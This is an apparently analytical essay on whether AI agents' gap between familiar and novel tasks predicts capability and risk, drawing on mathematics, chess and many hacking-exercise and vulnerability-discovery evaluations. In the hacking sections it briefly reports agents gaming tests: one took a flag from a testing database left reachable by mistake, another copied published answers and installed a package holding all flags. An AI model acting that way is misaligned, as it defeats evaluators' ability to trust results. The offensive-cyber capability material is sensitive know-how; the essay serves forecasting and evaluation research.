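# Familiar and novel tasks: whether the gap in AI agents' performance forecasts capability and risk

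## What makes a task familiar or novel, and how the gap is measured

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser and seeing the result of each action before it chooses the next. Agents do well on some tasks and badly on others that a person would find about as hard, and one explanation is familiarity. A *familiar task* has a solution that follows a pattern common in the model's training data. A *novel task* has no such pattern to follow, so the agent has to discover the solution, and sometimes the rules or the goal as well. The *familiar–novel gap* is the difference in performance between the two. Ideally the familiar and novel tasks would be equally hard for people, but in practice they rarely are.

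Suppose an agent breaks into nine of ten practice computers through textbook weaknesses, but only one of ten where the way in is unusual. A forecaster must decide which score is the better guide to future danger. It may be the low one, because well-defended targets have already closed the textbook weaknesses, and a high score on textbook problems may mostly reflect how many textbooks were in the training data. But attackers can do plenty of harm without unusual methods, and the low score may simply lag the high one by some months. The unusual tasks may also have been longer, harder or worse explained than the textbook ones, and familiarity may have had little to do with the result.

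Changes in the gap are ambiguous in the same way. A growing gap could mean that progress is confined to common patterns, or it could be an artefact of how the gap is calculated.

### From recall to exploration

Tasks differ in how much of the solution a model already has when it starts. Memorization is at one end of the scale, where the model has encountered the problem, or a very similar one, and reproduces the answer. The next step is applying a known method to a larger case, followed by recombination, where every piece is known and only the combination is new. *Exploration* is at the far end, and means acting to gain information about an unknown problem rather than applying a known method.

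*OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics problems for language models, has an example for most of this scale. A model that has learned to reason about an octagon gets a dodecagon. A model that has learned to find greatest common divisors and, separately, the roots of polynomials gets a problem that needs both. In the hardest class the model has practised going through cases one by one, and the test problem calls for a clever solution that runs in reverse. The inspiration for these classes was Margaret Boden's work on creativity. In Boden's terms, which *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) quotes, combinational creativity joins familiar ideas, exploratory creativity moves around inside an existing space of ideas, and transformational creativity alters or drops one of the rules that define the space. (The vocabulary is a trap here. The "explorative" problems in OMEGA are the dodecagon sort, a bigger case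 of the same thing, which is close to the opposite of exploration as researchers on agents use the word.)

Unlike recombination, or even a change of rules, exploration can't happen entirely in thought, because the missing information is in the environment. Agents characteristically fail at it by acting on prior knowledge before they have learned enough about their environment, a failure that *Look Before You Leap* (2026) calls premature exploitation. The paper measures how many of an environment's key states, objects and possible actions an agent discovers. Agents whose training rewarded only finished tasks explored narrowly and repeated themselves.

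*Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls exploration the key bottleneck for agents that learn by trial and reward. Its training method, which uses a memory to help the agent explore, improved on a standard method by 128.6% in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulated laboratory, and by 11.3% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. These are relative gains from different starting scores, so comparing them closely could mislead. Still, both teams treat exploration as something developers can train, and the ScienceWorld gain is large enough to count against the view that weakness at exploring is a fixed property of language models.

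One way to score exploration is *action efficiency*, which compares the number of actions an agent needs to complete a game level with the number needed by people seeing it for the first time. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs tests of reasoning, uses this measure in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a collection of small games without instructions. An agent that blindly tries everything scores poorly even if it eventually wins.

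### Skill, and the efficiency of acquiring it

The best-known theory behind the distinction between familiar and novel tasks comes from the AI researcher François Chollet. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can reach almost any level of skill with enough training data or hand-built knowledge. A chess program, for example, can beat every human and be unable to do anything else. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had.

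Such a measure has to allow for the fact that some new tasks are barely new. Chollet's term for this is *generalization difficulty*. Let T be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples, and S the shortest program that does well enough on the test. Write H(S) for the length of the shortest description of S, and H(S | T) for the length of the shortest description of S for someone who already has T. Then:

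generalization difficulty = H(S | T) / H(S)

A generalization difficulty near 0 means that the training solution already contains the test solution, and a value near 1 means that the training solution doesn't help. Take a system that has practised adding three-digit numbers. If the shortest program for the practice problems is the ordinary procedure for addition, then seven-digit sums have a generalization difficulty of about zero, even if nobody has ever written those numbers down. If the test sums are in base eight, the program has to change and the value rises. Chollet's measure of intelligence divides the generalization difficulty a system overcomes on each task by the system's prior knowledge plus its experience, then averages the results over a range of tasks.

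Nobody can compute this directly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task, and a large language model's "training examples" are a big share of everything people have put online. There are rough substitutes. *ARC-AGI-3*, for example, counted two of its games as too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs put end to end. But that check only compares the games with each other, and doesn't measure how similar they are to what a given model has seen before.

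It is also unclear whether forecasters should care about efficiency. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet in dialogue form, questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition, though it accepts efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence. An agent can also be dangerous without learning efficiently, since malicious code still runs even if the agent needed an enormous number of examples to learn to write it. Efficiency matters for danger when the agent meets something its training did not cover, and how often that happens depends on the type of danger.

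### Four things called novelty

People call a task novel for at least four different reasons, and an agent may cope with some of them and not others.

Some tasks are unfamiliar only on the surface. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question full of phrases like "phonological working memory" and "syntactic parsing" that amounts to which part of the brain is active when we learn new words. Anyone who understands the wording can answer from memory.

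Sometimes the rules are unknown. The agent has to find out by trying what its actions do, and perhaps also what counts as winning.

In other tasks, the rules and the goal are clear but the route to the goal is unusual. A *capture-the-flag challenge* is a hacking exercise in which the player proves success by retrieving a hidden string. Every player knows what to look for, but retrieving it may require exploiting a standard weakness or a very odd one.

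And sometimes the idea itself is new to humanity, as when someone proves a theorem that was open for decades.

None of these implies the others. A game without instructions can have unknown rules that a child works out in five minutes, and nobody would call the solution a discovery. An open problem can be written in standard notation, with rules that every student knows, and its proof may turn out to join two known methods that no one had thought of joining. Such a proof is new to humanity, but on the scale from recall to exploration it is only recombination. So a forecaster who concludes from a low score on unexplained games that agents cannot find unusual attacks needs a separate reason to think that difficulty with unknown rules implies difficulty finding unusual routes.

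### Secret training data

Once researchers have decided which kind of novelty they mean, they still have to establish that the task is new to the model. Developers of the leading models keep their training data secret, so outsiders can rarely check. Researchers call it *contamination* when a model's training data contains test problems or close variants of them.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for duplicates of test problems in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. They searched a 1% sample of the data from the first, largest stage of training and all of the data from the later stages. They counted a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test problem, however different the wording. They found duplicates of 76% of the problems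 in a test drawn from CodeForces, a programming competition site, and of every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. The CodeForces result is more surprising, because basic exercises such as flattening a nested list have few variations. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

The same team then trained the model further on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half the model had not trained on. It stayed flat on a related test, but that comparison is weak because the model started near chance. When duplicates made up about 4 in 10,000 training items, their natural rate, accuracy on the untrained half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Holding problems back therefore doesn't reliably make them novel if they are built the same way as problems already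 in circulation.

A model's own reasoning occasionally contains evidence that a task is familiar. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3, while reasoning about an earlier set of ARC puzzles, used the correct colour names for the numbers in the grids, although the prompt included neither the colour code nor the name of the test.

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) gets around the secrecy of training data by using a domain where anyone can estimate what is common. Its 500 familiar positions each occur at least 1,000 times in a public database of master games. Another 500, the near-familiar positions, come from ten random legal moves by each side and do not appear in the database. The 500 unfamiliar positions have the kings and up to ten other pieces a side placed on random squares. With little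 or no reasoning allowed, Gemini 3 Flash proposed an illegal move in 0.2% of the familiar positions, 8.2% of the near-familiar and 51.6% of the unfamiliar. The paper defines memorization as good performance on material like the training data, and generalization as good performance on material unlike it. These definitions can be used when the training data are secret, but they depend only on results. A model that worked out every move from first principles would also do well on common openings, and its success there would be counted as memorization.

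### Difficulty, length and vague instructions

The chess positions also show how easily novelty gets mixed up with difficulty. The side to move is in check in 54% of the unfamiliar positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones, and a player in check has few legal moves. Positions with a check account for between 57% and 97% of the illegal moves on unfamiliar boards, depending on the model. With those positions excluded, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves still rose from 32.7% on near-familiar boards to 51.7% on unfamiliar ones. Pleiss and colleagues accept that they cannot fully separate novelty from difficulty, since looking odd is part of what makes a chess position unfamiliar. They also did not test human players on the same boards.

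In programming, familiarity and ease are linked in the training data themselves. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate. A tester who sorts problems by whether the training data contain a similar problem will therefore also unintentionally sort them by ease.

Differences in task length also distort the measured gap. An agent that gets each sum right 95% of the time will get ten in a row right only 60% of the time, even though the tenth sum is as familiar as the first. If the novel tasks in a test take more steps than the familiar ones, part of the gap comes from accumulated error. Researchers usually express length as the time a human expert needs. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes at a stated success rate, often 50%.

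The measured gap depends partly on how much the instructions explain. A familiar task needs few instructions, because its pattern implies what a good answer looks like. A novel task needs more, and an agent may fail it only because it misunderstood what the tester wanted. The gap also depends on the *harness*, the software that supplies a model's inputs, memory and tools during a test, and on *elicitation*, the effort testers make, through harness, prompts and computing budget, to bring out what the model can do. In the chess study, Claude Opus 4.6 was limited to 1,024 tokens (word fragments) per answer and told to return only a move and a short justification in a fixed format. On 40% of the unfamiliar boards, and none of the familiar ones, it began by reasoning in free text and hit the limit. Its illegal-move rate on unfamiliar boards was 72.0% counting those answers and 54.3% excluding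 them. The remaining boards are not a random sample, so 54.3% is not a corrected score, but the token limit clearly affected the unfamiliar boards almost exclusively.

The best remedy so far is to rate these things separately. Zhou and colleagues wrote scales from 0 to "5 or above" for 18 demands a task can make. One is atypicality, or how unlikely the task is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks. "What is 2 + 2?" gets a 0, the sum of two numbers with sixteen or more digits gets a 3, and a request for twenty Formula 1 circuits shaped like constellations gets a 5. Other scales cover volume, which grows with the logarithm of the time a human would need, and various kinds of reasoning and knowledge. GPT-4o rated 16,108 test questions on these scales.

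Atypicality and volume correlated strongly with the other demands, which suggests that existing tests contain few tasks that are novel but short and easy, the kind one would want for measuring the gap. Even so, a simple statistical model could use the ratings to rank a language model's successes above its failures with a score of 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.75 on tests wholly absent from the statistical model's training data. The language models in the study are now old, and the atypicality ratings are informed guesses about what is online that were not checked against any developer's training data. The method is still much better than sorting tasks into two groups by eye.

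### Three measures of the gap

Even with fair sets of familiar and novel tasks, a tester can measure the gap in several ways, and these measures can move in opposite directions.

The simplest is the difference in percentage points. The second is the odds ratio. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so 60% is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Dividing the odds on familiar tasks by the odds on novel tasks gives the ratio. Here is an invented example with two generations of a model:

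| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks solved | 60% | 95% |
| Novel tasks solved | 10% | 50% |
| Difference | 50 points | 45 points |
| Odds ratio | 13.5 | 19 |

For the earlier model, the odds of success are 1.5 on familiar tasks and 0.11 on novel ones, an odds ratio of 13.5 (calculated before rounding). For the later model, the odds are 19 and 1, a ratio of 19. The odds ratio therefore grew by about two fifths, while the gap in percentage points shrank from 50 to 45. Both results are correct. The familiar score had only 40 points left to gain, which limits how far the gap in points can grow, while the odds ratio responds strongly to the fall in familiar failures from 40% to 5%. Percentage points are the better measure for someone who wants to know how many more novel tasks now get done. Someone who needs reliability should compare failure rates, since novel tasks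 used to fail 2.25 times as often as familiar ones and now fail ten times as often.

This happens with real data too. The next table shows the share of legal moves that Pleiss and colleagues report for four OpenAI configurations, with each move in computer notation, and adds the two measures.

| | Familiar boards | Unfamiliar boards | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37.2% | 4.2% | 33.0 points | 13.5 |
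| GPT-4o | 85.6% | 32.4% | 53.2 points | 12.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 97.0% | 35.0% | 62.0 points | 60 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 100% | 87.6% | 12.4 points | none |

From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the difference grew by 20 points while the odds ratio fell slightly. The last row has no odds ratio because a score of 100% would mean dividing by zero. The ratio is also very unstable when scores are near 0% or 100%. With 20 familiar tasks, one failure gives odds of 19 and two failures give odds of 9, so a single unlucky run can roughly halve the odds ratio.

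The same study also found mixed results for move quality, measured as the average value lost per move in hundredths of a pawn, with an illegal move counting as 1,000. More reasoning cut GPT-5's loss from about 846 to 299 on unfamiliar boards and from about 51 to 12 on familiar ones. The absolute gap fell by nearly two thirds, while the ratio rose from about 16 to about 25. The authors correctly describe the relative gap as widening, but a reader who saw only the ratio might not realize that the largest absolute improvement came on the most unfamiliar boards.

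The third measure is the lag, the number of months between when a model first reached a given score on familiar tasks and when a model first reached the same score on novel tasks. If the two models in the invented example came out a year apart, the lag is more than 12 months, because the later model is the first to reach 50% on novel tasks, and models had passed 50% on familiar tasks before the earlier one came out. An exact figure requires an assumption about when models first reached these scores on familiar tasks. If the logarithm of the odds of success on familiar tasks rose at a steady rate throughout, the lag was about 12 months for the earlier model and is about 14 for the later one.

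Of the three measures, the lag comes closest to giving forecasters the date they want, but it is also the hardest to obtain. Measuring it requires testing a series of models over several years on the same tasks with comparable harnesses, and waiting until the novel score reaches the chosen level. The lag may also differ between the 50% and 90% levels. Even when the lag is steady, the other figures can mislead, because the difference in points between two identical S-shaped curves a fixed number of months apart first grows and then shrinks.

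## Hacking exercises: standard attack patterns and unusual ones

Capture-the-flag challenges are a good place to look for a gap between performance on familiar and novel tasks. Organizers run hundreds of competitions a year, players publish solutions (known as write-ups) to many of the challenges, and there is little doubt about who succeeded because players have to find a hidden string. Sometimes the whole gap seems to appear within a single contest. In June 2025, Anthropic entered its model Claude in an invitation-only contest for technology companies. Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and climbed to fourth place, then solved two more over the next two days and finished 39th.

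The 15 challenges that Claude never solved may have required unusual methods, or they may just have been harder. Distinguishing these explanations would require sorting challenges by how standard the attack is and comparing scores.

### The DeepRed study

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on ten hacking challenges and concluded that agents do best on common attack patterns. Each challenge in the test, DeepRed, is a complete simulated computer with deliberate weaknesses. The agent attacks it from a second simulated computer with standard hacking tools and a web search that filters out known write-ups. To win, the agent must gain full administrative control of the target.

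All ten challenges come from one public collection and are of low to moderate difficulty. The models could cost at most $5 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. That cap excluded the most expensive models, so the results describe mid-priced agents and not the best available. Each model tried each challenge three times, with a limit of 60 steps per run.

In pilot tests no agent gained full control of any of the ten machines, so the researchers gave partial credit instead of counting wins. They turned the public write-up of each challenge into a list of checkpoints, such as recovering a password or getting a first foothold, and scored each run by the share of checkpoints reached. One language model summarized the log of each run, and another marked which checkpoints the agent had reached. These marks agreed with those of human raters at a kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance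 and 1 is perfect agreement. The human raters agreed with each other at 0.78.

GPT-5.1 Codex Max did best, averaging 35%. The next model reached 22%, and the weakest 5%. Agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to get lost. Some started over or repeated commands that had already failed. Others got into an ordinary user account and looked for the flag there without trying to gain more control.

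Al-Kaswan and colleagues then looked at which challenges the agents did well on. Whitedoor, Quick and SysAdmin follow a standard pattern, in which the attacker breaks in through a website and then turns limited access into full control (privilege escalation). Fuzzz, Thirteen and Todd have less conventional elements, such as hidden folders, disguised files or an odd network service. They think agents handle common workflows but struggle when they must combine a broad search with unusual clues.

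### Labels chosen after the results

The published scores allow a rough test of this reading. The averages and counts in the rest of this discussion of DeepRed are calculated from those scores and do not appear in the paper. The table shows each challenge's average over all ten models, the label the team gave it, if any, and whether the paper lists it under both web exploitation and privilege escalation.

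| Challenge | Average score | Team's label | Web exploitation and privilege escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitedoor | 24.6% | standard | yes |
| Quick | 23.5% | standard | yes |
| SysAdmin | 22.8% | standard | yes |
| Jan | 21.4% | none | no |
| Aria | 17.3% | none | no |
| Todd | 15.6% | unusual | no |
| Nexus | 15.2% | none | yes |
| HelpDesk | 14.8% | none | yes |
| Thirteen | 12.9% | unusual | no |
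| Fuzzz | 10.1% | unusual | no |

The three challenges labeled "standard" average 23.6%, and the three labeled "unusual" average 12.9%. Of the 4,200 ways to choose three standard and three unusual challenges from the ten, only 3 give a gap at least this large. This would be strong evidence if the team had chosen the six before running any agents. But the three standard examples are exactly the three highest scorers. Anyone who picks the top three after seeing the scores is guaranteed a large gap, and can usually find a trait those three share.

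A fairer test applies one rule to all ten challenges. If a challenge is standard when the paper lists it under both web exploitation and privilege escalation, then Nexus and HelpDesk are standard too, and both scored below Todd, one of the unusual ones. The five standard challenges now average 20.2% and the other five 15.5%. If the label had nothing to do with the scores, all 252 ways of choosing five standard challenges from the ten would be equally likely, and 19 of them (7.5%) would put the standard group at least this far ahead. Including leads at least this large for the other group doubles that to 15%.

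The difference fits what the team thought, but chance could easily produce it. The result also depends heavily on single labels. Jan's label is debatable, because it begins with a web flaw too but then depends on a badly configured login service. If Jan counts as standard, the averages become 20.4% and 14.0%, and only 7 of the 210 possible splits (3.3%) give a gap at least as large, which is below the 5% threshold that many researchers use for statistical significance.

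More challenges would help more than more runs, because each challenge's average already rests on 30 runs. Scores also aren't quite comparable across challenges, since agents get more points for the same progress when a write-up spells out many easy early steps. The team describes the hard challenges as needing both non-standard discovery and careful tracking of many steps, so length is a possible explanation as well as novelty.

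### Searching too narrowly

Fuzzz, the challenge with the lowest score in DeepRed, involves guessing the names of hidden folders from long lists of likely words. This is tedious but not unusual work for a professional.

*AI Agents vs Humans*, from the cloud security company Wiz, reports the same weakness in stronger agents. Wiz and Irregular, a lab that tests AI models for security risks, built ten websites, each with a flaw modelled on a real incident. An experienced human tester had already solved all ten when three models from mid-to-late 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each solved the same nine.

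Six of the nine solved challenges cost less than $1 per success, including the cost of failed attempts, and the other three cost between $1 and $10. On those three, the agents succeeded in only 30% to 60% of runs. Wiz counts them as solved because an attacker can retry cheaply. At a 30% success rate, five independent runs give an 83% chance of at least one success. The agents were also very quick when they recognized a pattern. One identified a site's software from the layout of a generic error message and solved the challenge in six steps.

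Agents did worse when they had to decide where to look. One of the three challenges they solved less reliably involved an ordinary flaw, a folder of uploaded files left open to the internet, which an experienced tester would find early. The agents wrote their own short lists of folder names instead of using the standard tools, and when the right name was missing, they moved on to sophisticated attacks that failed. In the challenge that no agent solved, the way in was through credentials left in the public history of the company's code, but the agents kept attacking the website and never checked that history.

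Wiz and Irregular also gave the agents a whole domain with all the challenges on it, without saying which part to attack. The agents found fewer of the flags, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much, though still only $1 to $10. They jumped between sites and tested each one superficially, while the human tester had focused on promising signs.

Something similar happened in a real incident. An agent that started from about five known folders made some 500 tool calls in an hour and found nothing. A human investigator then searched with a much longer word list and within about five minutes found an exposed management page that still accepted its default password. This is a single case, and the comparison is not quite fair to the agent, because the investigator had watched it fail first and the few folders in its instructions may have kept it focused on them.

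None of these missed routes required an undocumented attack. Textbooks cover open folders, leaked credentials and default passwords. The agents generally failed to widen their search, which is a problem of exploration rather than knowledge of attacks. One agent did widen its search when it ran out of ideas on its target. It turned to the test system itself and took the flag from a database that the testers had left reachable by mistake. The testers reasonably called this cheating, but the agent had also found an unplanned route by looking somewhere new.

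Wiz predicted that better tools and task tracking would reduce the problem, and later results are consistent with that. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy is the institute's hardest range so far, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke through it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the public would not get the same behaviour. Zero Energy differs from Wiz's test and doesn't measure how much the agents' searching improved, but an agent that can only follow a route laid out for it could not have solved it.

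### Finding the flaw and exploiting it

In binary exploitation challenges, agents fail mostly after they have found the flaw, so discovery is not always the hard part. Binary exploitation means attacking a compiled program, often by corrupting its memory. For *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama collected 28 such challenges from competitions held after the training data of both tested models ended, so the agents are unlikely to have seen them before. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, and Codex CLI, running GPT-5.3, had up to three one-hour attempts at each challenge. Two specialists read the log of every failed run and recorded how far the agent had got.

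| Challenges in which the agent | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| found the flaw | 27 | 26 |
| showed that it could trigger the flaw | 26 | 26 |
| learned where things were in memory | 15 | 18 |
| captured the flag | 11 | 16 |

Agents' performance drops sharply against a standard defence in modern operating systems, which place parts of a program at random positions in memory. An attacker therefore has to make the program reveal a position before taking control of it. Agents often tried to take control without this step, and the attack crashed. In other cases, the agent did not notice that triggering the flaw had damaged the program's memory, and kept retrying an approach that could no longer work.

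The difficulty here seems to come more from long chains of dependent steps than from novelty. When Fujiwara and colleagues doubled the time limit on the unsolved challenges, the totals solved rose from 11 to 16 and from 16 to 23. Some of that gain may come from trying again, since only the failures got another chance. On eight of the hardest challenges, the team gave each agent the logs of its own failed attempts, and the success rate per attempt rose from 2% to 26%. Because agents' results improved this much with an extra hour or logs of earlier failures, their initial failures are a poor basis for forecasting what they cannot do.

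On websites, unlike in the binary study, the main difficulty is recognizing the flaw. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 web challenges without public solutions. GPT-5 solved 19 in each of three set-ups, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 also solved 19, and the older GPT-4.1 solved 9. In the most structured set-up, a planning component had to name the flaw before the attack began. It named the flaw correctly in 23 challenges, and the agent solved 19 of those. Failure to recognize the flaw thus accounted for 7 of the 11 failures, compared with only 3 of the two agents' 29 combined failures in the binary study.

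A likely reason for the difference is how much the agent has to search. In a binary challenge, it has one small program that it knows contains a flaw, and it can check that program against a fairly short list of memory errors. Web challenges include flaws of *business logic*, where every component works as designed but an attacker can abuse the application's rules, for instance by doing things in an order its designers did not expect. These flaws are specific to each application, so no list contains them. Bouchari and colleagues found that both systems consistently missed them, whether the challenge was rated easy or harder, and looked for common technical errors instead.

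That makes business logic better evidence for a familiar–novel gap than anything in DeepRed, because difficulty alone does not explain the gap, but the sample is only three challenges. Other failures in the same study had nothing to do with novelty. The agents recognized all three challenges that involved planting a script in a web page but could not complete them because the harness had no browser to run the script. Judged by final scores alone, both kinds of failure would look like things agents can't do.

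### New challenges and disguised ones

Another approach is to compare challenges the agent could have seen before with new ones, whatever the type of attack. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, entered agents in five live competitions in 2025, whose challenges had not yet been published, and also ran them on a well-known set of challenges from 2017 to 2023. The average success rate was 14.4% on the old set and 6.3% live. Contamination is one explanation. The live challenges may also have been harder, although a community website's ratings of the competitions suggest roughly similar difficulty, and Lee and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the two explanations. The models, such as GPT-4.1, were already old when the study came out. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets, so forecasters could have used the old set to predict which model would do best live, even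 though it overstated the success rates.

Agents could also find answers to the old set online. When one agent was given a web search tool, its score rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, partly because it copied answers, which shows neither familiarity nor skill. In one case it installed a software package that contained the flags for the whole set.

*Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) held the attack constant by taking 16 challenges that leading models could already solve and rewriting the code without changing the flaw. Renaming everything in the code barely affected agents' success, though it should have hurt them if they were relying on the look of a known challenge. The average success rate was 88.5% when only useless loops were added, 64.0% when loops, conditions, functions and comments were added together, and 28.4% when a tool scrambled and compressed the code. Scrambled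 code is also harder to read, so the last drop doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity. The renaming result is more informative because it counts against simple recall as the explanation for these agents' success.

Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, followed the 2025–26 season as players and observers. They found that the web challenges still resisting agents had no published precursor for a model to recognize, and that this resistance faded once someone published a write-up. If that is right, the gap on a fixed set of challenges can close because the novel challenges become familiar, even if agents get no better at discovery. A forecaster would need new challenges every year to tell whether agents had improved at discovery or the challenges had become familiar.

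The same observers report that language models solved all but one very hard problem in the binary-exploitation set of the 2026 qualifying round of DiceCTF, a leading competition. In April 2025, Anthropic had found that Claude could not solve any challenges in two of the hardest contests. The change is too large to be explained by the differences in contests and participants alone. Macaulay and colleagues also found models unexpectedly strong at attacking web browsers, which they attribute to the large amount of published research on the subject. However, the two agents in the binary study solved none of three challenges on the engines that run scripts inside browsers and similar programs. With only three challenges, it is hard to tell whether these findings conflict.

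For a while, the best human teams still solved more challenges than the best AI teams. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a November 2025 contest in which the best teams with AI worked three to four times faster than those without, but the only team to finish all 36 challenges was human. The best AI team finished 32. Some challenges remain hard for reasons other than intellectual novelty. At another event, Insomni'hack, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. The other three involved a file so large that the organizers had to hand it out physically, a video game on a real console, and talking the organizers into something in person.

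### RAND's retest

The clearest comparison of hacking with and without AI comes from *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a study by RAND, a non-profit research organization. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, half of whom had AI tools, attempted three simulated attacks. The attacks ran from start to finish and covered networks, operating systems and software flaws. Novices with AI completed the easiest attack 18 percentage points more often than novices without it, and the difference for technically skilled participants was 5 points, but AI's effects on completion were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

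RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, report that the agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the human operators did little beyond dealing with unresponsive processes. A forecast based on the first study's results for the harder attacks would have been wrong by April 2026, three months after the last participant finished.

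Better models are only part of the explanation. The participants in the first study used chatbots and had to carry out the attacks themselves, while Claude Code ran commands and read the results on its own. Half of the participants with AI had also met refusals, which slowed them down. And in the retest, one model made use of progress that a different model had left behind on the target, so not every solution started from scratch. (RAND points out that real attackers' agents could do the same with systems that someone has already broken into.)

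RAND did not sort its challenges into familiar and novel ones, so we cannot tell from the retest whether the gap between them grew or shrank. The harder attacks may have been difficult for people because they were long, and agents may have solved them with standard methods. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that exercises of this kind may be approaching saturation, where agents solve nearly everything and scores no longer distinguish between them. Agents still have room to improve on harder sets. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, that model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. RAND recommends adding active defenders who can detect and respond to attacks, since a target that never reacts lacks much of what makes a real network difficult to break into.

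## Finding unknown flaws in real software

The people who set a hacking exercise know it has a solution, but a file in real software may contain no serious flaw, and experts have often read it many times already. Finding a flaw in real software is therefore better evidence of discovery than capturing a flag in an exercise, provided we distinguish three kinds of work.

*Reproduction* means producing an input that triggers a flaw someone else has described. *Discovery* means finding a flaw that nobody has reported, known as a zero-day because the developers have had zero days to fix it. *Exploitation* means turning a flaw into an attack. A flaw may only crash a program, and the attacker has to work out how to make the program run their own code. Attackers don't always need discovery, because they can use published flaws against people who haven't installed the fix. Defenders can often repair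 a flaw without exploiting it.

### Reproducing a flaw from its description

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can reproduce 1,507 past flaws in 188 open-source projects. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs huge numbers of random inputs until something breaks (fuzzing). All are memory errors, mainly in programs written in C or C++. For each flaw, the agent gets the code from before the repair, typically more than 1,000 files, and a description with a median length of 24 words. It must produce an input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one, which shows that it has triggered the right flaw.

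Of the eleven models that the team compared on the full set, Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score, 17.9%. GPT-5 reached 22.0% on a random subset of 300 flaws when it could reason at length. The team also varied how much information it gave GPT-4.1:

| Information in addition to the code | Flaws reproduced |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5% |
| Description | 9.4% |
| Description and a record of where the program crashed | 13.1% |
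| All of these and the repair itself | 17.1% |

The scoring exaggerates the familiar–novel gap suggested by the drop from 9.4% to 3.5%. An agent without a description has to discover the flaw itself, and it could find a different real flaw but get no credit because its input would crash the repaired version too. Even in the main tests, with descriptions, agents accidentally triggered nine zero-days that were still in the latest versions of the programs, where they had been for at least 969 days on average. The team then ran agents on the latest versions of 431 projects without any descriptions. GPT-4.1 found 7 zero-days and GPT-5 found 22, with 4 in common. Models that failed more than three quarters of a reproduction test were therefore already discovering flaws in software that people were using.

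Contamination seems to have mattered little. Three of the four models checked did slightly better on flaws published after their training data ended. GPT-4.1 did worse, reproducing 5.6% of the newer flaws against 9.7% of the older ones, but chance could explain the difference. Without descriptions, it reproduced 5 of the 142 newer flaws, or 3.5%, the same as its overall rate. The complexity of the required input mattered much more. When the known triggering input was shorter than ten bytes, GPT-4.1 succeeded 43.5% of the time. At 100 bytes or more, its success rate never exceeded 6.4%.

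Tech Jack Solutions, citing Anthropic's documentation, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 83.1% on the full set in April 2026. Anthropic had released that model only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in its review *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw and that the test is essentially saturated. Epoch also found no unsaturated test of finding flaws in source code, so forecasters have the least data on the stage where novelty should matter most.

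### Turning a flaw into an attack

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests the step after CyberGym, which is turning a flaw into a working attack. It gives agents 898 real flaws, each with a description and an input that triggers it. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs scripts) and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. To succeed, an agent must run code with privileges it should not have and use them to retrieve a hidden string. A second agent then checks that the attack used the flaw supplied.

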